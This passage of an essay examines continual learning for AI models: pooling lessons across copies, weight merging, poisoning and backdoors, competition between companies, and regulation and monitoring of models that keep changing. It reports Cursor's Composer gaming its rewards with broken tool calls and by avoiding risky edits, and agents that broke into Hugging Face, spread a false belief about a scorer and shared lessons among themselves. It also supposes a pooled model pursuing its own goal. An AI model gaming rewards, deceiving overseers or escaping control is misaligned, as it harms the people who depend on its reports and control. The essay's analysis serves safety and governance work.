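A copy working alone gains one lesson a week, so even the worst case here yields ten times as many. But this depends on the developer finding and discarding the lessons that conflict. If the developer kept every transferable lesson, and each conflicting lesson did as much harm as a good one helped, the weekly gain would be 10,000 × f × (1 − 2c), where f is the share of lessons that transfer and c is the share of those that conflict. Pooling would then add nothing if half the transferable lessons conflicted, and would make every copy worse if more than half did.

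The two numbers, f and c, are also linked, because stating a lesson more broadly tends to raise both. For example, "The bursar refuses requests after the fifteenth" applies to only one office. "Submit requests early" applies almost everywhere, but somewhere it will conflict with the advice of a copy whose finance office loses requests submitted before the deadline.

Pooling could still make use of lessons that hold only locally. If 300 of 1,000 copies found that their finance office had a deadline nobody had mentioned, the next copy would know to ask about one on its first day, much as an office manager who had already worked in several universities would. The copy would still have to find out the date itself.

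Many of the lessons will also be duplicates. Suppose that there are 5,000 different transferable lessons to learn, all equally common, and that the pool receives 800 lessons a week at random. The pool would contain about 4,000 of the 5,000 after ten weeks, but would gain only about 800 more in the next ten. Patel similarly expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth probably nothing important that the others had missed. A reader of his essay objected that in some jobs even the billionth copy might see something new. That would be true of jobs in which rare cases matter a great deal, perhaps including politics.

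Identical copies may also overlook the same things. Sutskever doubted that literal copies of himself would add much to his research, because a team benefits from people who think differently. Copies in different jobs would at least have different experiences, but if none of them could tell when a professor's "fine" meant "no", pooling their experience of a thousand meetings wouldn't teach them to.

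### How copies could combine what they learned

Averaging weights is the oldest of the practical methods. In federated learning, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google described in 2017, a server sends a model to many devices. Each device trains its copy on its own data and sends back the new weights, and the server combines them:

w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k is the set of weights from device k, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples across all devices. A device with 300 examples therefore counts three times as much as one with 100. Google has used the method to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard without collecting what people type.

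Federated learning works best when the devices see similar data. Suppose one office needs a weight in the model to rise by 0.4 and another needs it to fall by 0.4. Averaging the two changes leaves the weight where it was, so neither office gets what it needs. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018), Yue Zhao and colleagues gave each device examples of only one category, and accuracy fell by up to 55 per cent. Giving every device the same small set of examples as well recovered much of the loss. Data from different professions would differ at least as much as the data on Zhao's devices, and combining the copies only every few months would let their weights diverge further.

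A developer can instead train a separate adapter of extra weights for each job and merge the adapters later. The adapters' changes can conflict, and *TIES-Merging* (Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to reduce these conflicts. It discards the smallest changes, works out whether the remaining changes to each weight add up to an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. On eleven language tasks, separate adapters averaged about 71 per cent and the merged version about 66. The loss was larger with complete image models for eight tasks. The separate models averaged about 90 per cent, compared with 66 for a simple average of their weights and 74 for Yadav's method.

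A single image model trained on the data for all eight tasks together scored about 89 per cent. One model had room for all eight skills, so the merging must have caused the loss. The best way to pool what copies learn may therefore be to collect their records and train one model on all of them at once, but this takes more computing power and requires every workplace to hand over its records.

A shared memory lets copies pool what they learn without changing the weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed on discoveries this way within days, but they also spread a false belief about the test's scorer. Adding notes can also crowd out useful ones, as it did for Hu and colleagues' model. Patel expects future systems to combine several methods, including written summaries, direct exchange of the numbers inside the models, and precise edits to the weights. He also mentions that keeping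 the agents communicating in words or other discrete symbols may help, because having to condense an experience can turn it into an insight.

These experiments merged skills at short tasks with clear scores. They provide little evidence of how much would be retained if someone merged six months of office experience from thousands of copies, especially judgement that is hard to write down.

### Lessons that nobody should trust

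Rich Sutton told Patel that a copy sent away to learn might change too much for the original to absorb what it brought back. He was more worried that a mind that absorbed everything a copy had learned about, say, Indonesia might be corrupted by a virus or a hidden goal, and he warned that "you can lose your mind this way". Unwanted values could spread through a shared memory in the same way.

Sutton offered no experiments, but there is evidence that small amounts of poison can be enough. In 2018, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a single participant in one round of federated learning could plant a hidden behaviour in the shared model, such as labelling certain cars as birds while classifying other pictures normally. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever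 its prompt contained a particular phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights. If lessons worked like those documents, 250 compromised copies out of 10,000 could supply enough malicious lessons in a week.

A developer could accept a lesson only when several copies had reported it independently. This would stop a lone attacker, but it would also reject lessons that only one copy had learned, and those rare lessons are the main reason to add a billionth copy. It would not stop errors that all the copies made.

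### Whether the first company would run away with it

In *Satya Nadella* (November 2025), Patel asked Nadella, the head of Microsoft, what would happen if another company had a model that learned every job at once. Nadella answered that if a single model was the most widely used in the world, saw all the data and learned continually, "that's game set match and you shut shop". He didn't expect this to happen. He said that companies use several models, much as they use several kinds of database, and that the benefits of pooled data would not appear in every industry and country at the same time. Microsoft sells access to models from several developers, so Nadella has an interest in this being true.

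Patel quoted the remark in his December essay with a different condition. He agreed that a sudden, complete solution to continual learning would decide which company won, but he expected a company to release a partial solution first. Customers would try it, and rivals would work out how it was done and soon copy and slightly improve it. He pointed out that earlier, supposedly self-reinforcing advantages, such as data from chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition.

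The reader who brought up the billionth copy replied that earlier advances had spread because they depended on data available to everyone, whereas experience from inside thousands of companies would be private. Chatbot conversations were private too, which supports Patel, but companies could learn far less from them than a system that really learned on the job could learn from its work. A rival that copied the method could start learning, but it would still lack the experience that the leader already had.

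How much a head start matters depends on how soon the lessons run out. Epoch AI has put the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones at about four months. Suppose a rival starts pooling lessons 17 weeks after the leader, with as many copies and the same 5,000 lessons to find. By then the leader has found about 4,670. After another 17 weeks, the leader has found about 4,980 and the rival 4,670, so the gap has nearly closed. The gap would stay wide if new lessons kept appearing, and would grow if the leader's better model attracted more customers and therefore gained more experience. Even a lead that lasts only four months might matter in a struggle for power.

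Sutskever expects rivals to specialise. One company might put a lot of computing power and experience into litigation, and others would decide it wasn't worth starting from scratch. Patel replied that the first company with a human-like learner could put a copy in every job before the others had one. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that things would go differently in practice. His account of specialisation implies that an early lead in a field could last, because the effort of catching up would deter rivals.

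Clients would also limit how much the leader could learn. Many business contracts already forbid a developer from training on the client's data. If 70 per cent of the workplaces refused to share anything, the 800 lessons a week in the earlier example would fall to 240. Banks, ministries and law firms have the strongest reasons to refuse, and they also have the knowledge most useful for gaining power. An AI system acting against people's wishes might ignore the contracts, but it would still have to get the lessons out without anyone noticing.

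### Who would gain the power

Patel argues that once companies can copy skilled labour, their advantage will come from knowledge and data that others can't get. General Motors could hire engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack the driving records that Tesla's software learned from. He expects companies to grow much larger, because copies of one model can work together easily. But he doubts that a single company would necessarily take over the whole economy, since a very large company needs profits and losses in a real market to find out when its plans are wrong.

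The gains might go to a company other than the one that built the model. Nadella described a "winner's curse", in which a developer does the expensive research and another company gets much the same result from an open model. A company with plenty of its own data could train that open model on what its agents had learned. The pooled learning might then belong to Microsoft or a large bank, and the developer would have no access to it.

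The pool's legal owners might also have little control over it. Patel expects AI managers to know almost everything about their company while its shareholders still know next to nothing. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever imagined a person whose AI earns money and argues for their interests in politics, then sends a short report. The person replies "Great, keep it up", and no longer takes any real part in what happens.

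The pooled model would be in a strong position if it had aims of its own. Marta knows whose signature nobody checks in one department, whereas the model could know this about thousands of organisations. It would also know which security teams were slow to respond and which officials relied on its advice. Patel thinks copies of one model would all work towards the company's profits, unlike human managers, who have interests of their own. If the model had a different goal, its copies might work together just as well towards that.

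A single pool of lessons gives people one place to intervene. Whoever runs it can test the combined model before sending it out, keep the previous version, and stop distributing lessons if something goes wrong. They would lose that control if the copies found a way to share lessons among themselves, as the agents in the Hugging Face breach did.

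## Whether companies will keep weights frozen after release

A company that stopped distributing lessons for safety's sake would fall behind any competitor that kept distributing them. As a safeguard, freezing weights has the same weakness, because it protects people only as long as companies keep doing it, and they have commercial reasons to stop.

### Why a company would let its model learn

Real use reveals mistakes that a company's own tests miss. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its model Composer on simulated software projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulator can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the programmer is much harder to copy. So even in programming, which companies can simulate better than almost any other work, a model learns some things best from real people.

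Customers would also find it hard to leave a model that learned. Today, a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel compares giving up a model that has learned a business to firing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement from scratch. Customers would foresee this, but avoiding it would mean doing without a model that improves. He expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who let models train on their work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

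Competition could also shorten the testing before release. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Patel argues that if models learned mainly from use, a company would lose four months of lessons through such a delay, and a rival with a slightly worse model could catch up by releasing it sooner. Safety testers would then have less time to examine a model, and their findings would go out of date faster.

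### What companies had released by December 2026

Most of the learning that had reached ordinary customers took the form of memory features. ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations since April 2025, and Anthropic gave Claude a memory for business teams that September. Neither feature changes the model's weights, but conversations can affect the weights of later models, because OpenAI trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out. Anthropic adopted a similar policy in August 2025, under which it can keep the chats for up to five years. Neither company trains on business customers' chats by default. The professor who had his students correct ChatGPT may therefore have helped train a later model, though only months afterwards and along with millions of other conversations.

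Cursor has cut that delay to hours. It collects billions of tokens from people working with the current version of Composer, turns their responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version for lost abilities and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28 per cent more often after this training, and people sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor measured these gains itself and doesn't say how many cycles they took.

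The training also taught Composer to game its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, since real people notice when the work isn't done. This is plausible for code that has to run, but people don't always object to being misled, as OpenAI found when users' ratings helped make GPT-4o more flattering.

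A company can do this without building a leading model from scratch. Cursor says Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each version of Composer still has frozen weights, though only for five hours.

Other companies sell retraining to individual customers. Google's Vertex AI platform lets them add an adapter to Gemini, which Transformer compares to sticking notes in a cookbook. By that comparison, an adapter works for small changes but is impractical for turning the model to a very different subject.

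Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees and a valuation of $300 million, has opened its retraining platform to the public, Inc. Russia reports. Customers connect the platform to their own applications, and it retrains an open model on feedback from real work. Two clients, Harvey and Rogo, use it to teach models the finer points of contracts and company valuations. According to MediaPost, Trajectory retrains models weekly and hopes eventually to do so every hour or after every interaction. Its founders say people must stay in control of the training, and that this control makes it much safer than letting an AI system improve itself.

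*Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 极客公园, describes two more such products from July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open model meant for fine-tuning. Mind Lab released Macaron V1, which adds four adapters to a frozen model, for conversation, agent work, programming and interface design. But the article says no team has completed the whole loop, in which a deployed model acts, finds a useful signal in the result, and uses it to update its own weights without people running the process.

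### Whether Douglas was right about 2026

Sholto Douglas predicted on the No Priors podcast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). How accurate he was depends on what he would find satisfying. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted that better memory and longer context windows would make a modest kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, and by that standard he was roughly right. He was partly right if frequent retraining on live use counts, since Cursor and Trajectory both offer it, although people still design the rewards.

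Judged by Marta's job, the forecast was wrong. No leading AI company appears to have released a general model whose weights learn from ordinary use. In November, Patel still couldn't get a satisfactory video editor out of GPT-6. Research did advance, for example with Google's sleep method.

### What holds companies back

Forgetting may no longer be the main obstacle. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan says it is less of an issue now because large models have more room for new skills, adapters interfere less with old skills, and developers can mix old examples into new training. Sequoia Capital reports that Rich Sutton considers it "totally curable". But an article in Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

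Serving a separate model to each customer is expensive. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve everyone using the same weights at that moment. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when more than 2,400 conversations share its weights. A person with a private copy might need over 100 times as much computing power for the same work. A large bank could use its own copy enough to run it efficiently, but Marta's department could not.

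Adapters avoid most of this cost because customers can share the same large base model. 极客公园 reports that Fireworks AI keeps hundreds of adapters on one base model and picks the right one for each request. It also reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, found that adapters match full retraining in most post-training. If he is right, cost will matter mainly for jobs that require a model to learn more than an adapter can hold.

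Learning from customers also exposes a company to sabotage and leaks. Anyone who uses the model can try to teach it something harmful, and a few hundred bad documents may be enough. A model that learned from one law firm might reveal a client's secrets to another. Giving each firm its own adapter would contain both problems, but the firms would then no longer benefit from what the model learned at other firms. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Trajectory's Arjun Karanam discusses how to learn from interactions without training on customers' data. That would help with privacy, but Sequoia has invested in Trajectory, so it has an interest in making the problem look solvable.

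### Learning without losing the certificate

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the decisive drawback of continual learning is loss of certification. After a release, people test the model, try to break it, build software around it and sometimes certify it. This work applies to one particular file of weights, so people have to repeat it when retraining produces a different file.

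Liu and colleagues' remedy uses the gaps that rounding leaves. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight as one of 16 codes, along with a scale shared by a group of weights. Many nearby values get the same code. If the permitted values were 0.1 apart, for instance, 0.3 would stand for everything between 0.25 and 0.35. Liu and colleagues call this range a cell, and they let each weight move only within its own cell. A weight stored as 0.3 could move to 0.33, and rounding would still return it to 0.3. They keep the changes in a separate file, so an operator can subtract them and recover the certified model exactly.

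The training can't push a weight out of its cell, because it sets each weight by the formula

w = ŵ + M tanh(s u)

Here ŵ is the stored value, M is the furthest the weight may move, u is the change computed in training, and s is a constant. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the weight w always stays within M of ŵ. If M is 0.05 and the tanh term is 0.6, a stored value of 0.3 becomes 0.33.

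The method added 83 to 99 per cent of a set of real facts to published versions of Qwen and Gemma models. The models could also combine facts from separate sentences to reach conclusions that were not in the training text. But each task uses up some of the cells' capacity. In one series of tests, Liu and colleagues calculated that a model could learn at most 2.3 to 3.4 times what it had learned from its first task.

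An operator can make more room by rounding the updated weights into a new file, which then needs its own certificate. Liu and colleagues did this after every second task in a series of six, and also trained the model again on old material. A model with eight billion weights kept at least 92.8 per cent of what it had learned from each earlier task, but it learned new tasks more slowly. In one run, its score on a task it had just learned fell from 0.76 at the start of the series to 0.38 at the end.

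Liu and colleagues don't claim that the certificate covers the model after it has learned. The updated model behaves differently, and the operator has only a verified earlier version to return to. GPT-6 Astra's edits to a small model showed that a small change in the weights can make a large difference. Marta's university could therefore prove that its assistant still contained the approved file and still not know how the assistant would handle the next purchase request.

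### Rules for products that change

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows for systems that keep learning. A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, has to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and another after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. Changes that the system makes by learning don't count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents. Providers also have to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next.

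The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some updates to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, it could use images from a new scanner to retrain a program that reads X-rays, provided the new version passed the plan's tests. It couldn't use the same plan to make the program diagnose a different disease.

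Both sets of rules work best when a provider can say beforehand what its system will learn. The maker of the X-ray program can do that. The maker of Marta's assistant could say that it would learn "local procedures", but that description is so broad that it would permit nearly anything. A more precise description would not cover what the assistant learns about the bursar.

General-purpose models raise a further problem, because the law often uses the computing power used to train a model as a sign of how capable it is. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, points out that the AI Act and California's SB 53 both do this. If models gained abilities after release, this measure would become less reliable and safety audits would go out of date.

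Learning would also make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer carefully trains a model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent then uses it in ways that unintentionally teach it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may not have known how to prevent it. Today AI companies understand their models best and control what the models can do, so they are the natural target for regulation. Learning would give some of that control to people who understand the models much less. Wilf-Townsend thinks this would also weaken proposals to regulate AI companies' practices instead of their models, because important changes would happen after the companies had finished their work.

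In June 2026, Arthur Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in *Position* that tests before release increasingly miss some of what models can do, even when the weights are fixed. Users can give a model more computing time, build better software around it, or connect it to things its developer never had, such as classified data. One technique that uses more computing time let a Qwen model with four billion weights perform about as well as much larger reasoning models. Goemans and colleagues expect continual learning to make the problem worse, because models could be deliberately poisoned or accidentally lose their safety training. They recommend monitoring models after release. They also want testers to ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, because its absolute limit is increasingly hard to find. If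 they are right, regulators would need much of this monitoring and testing even if every company kept its weights frozen.

### Predicting how a system will change

The most obvious precaution would be to retest a system each time it learns something. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user. Even a single shared model would need retesting about 1,750 times a year if it were updated every five hours, as Cursor's is.

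One proposal is for testers to study how a system tends to change. Before release, they would put many copies through long simulated histories, with some users behaving normally and others trying to corrupt the system. Now and then they would switch off a copy's learning, measure its abilities and habits, and let it continue. They could use the results to train a monitor to predict how a deployed copy's next experiences will change it. The operator could then pause the learning or restore an earlier version before anything went wrong.

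Pacchiardi and colleagues don't estimate how much testing this would take, but simple statistics suggest it would be a lot. If testers run n independent histories and none goes wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand good histories would still be consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, or 30 bad copies among 10,000. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one copy in 10,000 fails, testers would need about 30,000 good histories, each covering months of simulated work.

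The simulations could also mislead. Learning systems may be chaotic, like the weather, with tiny differences growing until prediction fails. If differences doubled every week, measuring a system ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only a little over three weeks. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, only one of which appears in the simulation. An office assistant with patient colleagues might learn to ask questions when unsure, while one whose colleagues scolded it for asking might learn to guess. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how common these problems are. They suggest testing for them in memory systems already in use, and would like developers to prefer learning methods that make small differences shrink.

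Repeated tests may also become less informative. Chan warns that a system that learns continually could adapt to them. Switching off learning during a test prevents the system from learning from it directly, but a developer who keeps only the versions that pass will still end up with versions that suit the test. Chan suggests checks that remain valid when the facts change. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, whatever the laws are that year. Similarly, Marta's assistant should treat a professor's late request as it treats a student's, whatever the deadline is.

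In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. The proposal is easiest to apply when training has stages, because someone can judge the argument between them. If training never ended, every working day would be part of a training run. A company would have to create stopping points, for example after a fixed amount of learning, or argue that its update method was safe whatever the model learned. The FDA accepts a similar argument for narrow medical software, where a test can show whether an update worked, but the argument would be much harder to make for an assistant that learns from office politics.

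### Four ways to limit learning

A ban on changing weights after release would be hard to define. Cursor keeps replacing its frozen model, Composer, with new versions, so a ban would either allow this or forbid ordinary new versions. A minimum time between versions might solve the problem for large companies, but it would do little about people who retrain open models such as Inkling. A ban might also lead companies to rely more on memory, which made the frozen agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments more willing to carry out harmful requests.

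Regulators could instead allow updates within limits. In-cell learning limits how far each weight moves, and the FDA's plans limit what an update is for. The Rio Times reports that Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model an AI system makes by editing its own weights. The main objection is that neither limiting weight changes nor requiring paperwork reliably limits behaviour. A person who has to approve four or five versions a day will also soon stop examining them closely.

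A text-only rule would let a system learn without limit, as long as it stored its lessons in notes that people could read and delete. The system would lose little by storing facts and many procedures this way. But people may stop reading the notes once there are too many, and even accurate notes can mislead a system. The rule would also forbid the updates that seem most promising for improving judgement. If those updates started to work well, companies would have a strong reason to break the rule.

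Patel prefers monthly or quarterly inspections, if the government wants safety tests at all. He thinks it is too early to fix a safety regime in law, because nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year. Inspections would still make sense if companies stopped freezing weights. Inspectors could examine a system's notes and adapters along with the model. Their main weakness is the time between inspections. Cursor could release more than 400 versions in a quarter, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed less than a week. Somebody would have to monitor individual copies between inspections, and Wilf-Townsend warns that this could seriously intrude on users' privacy.
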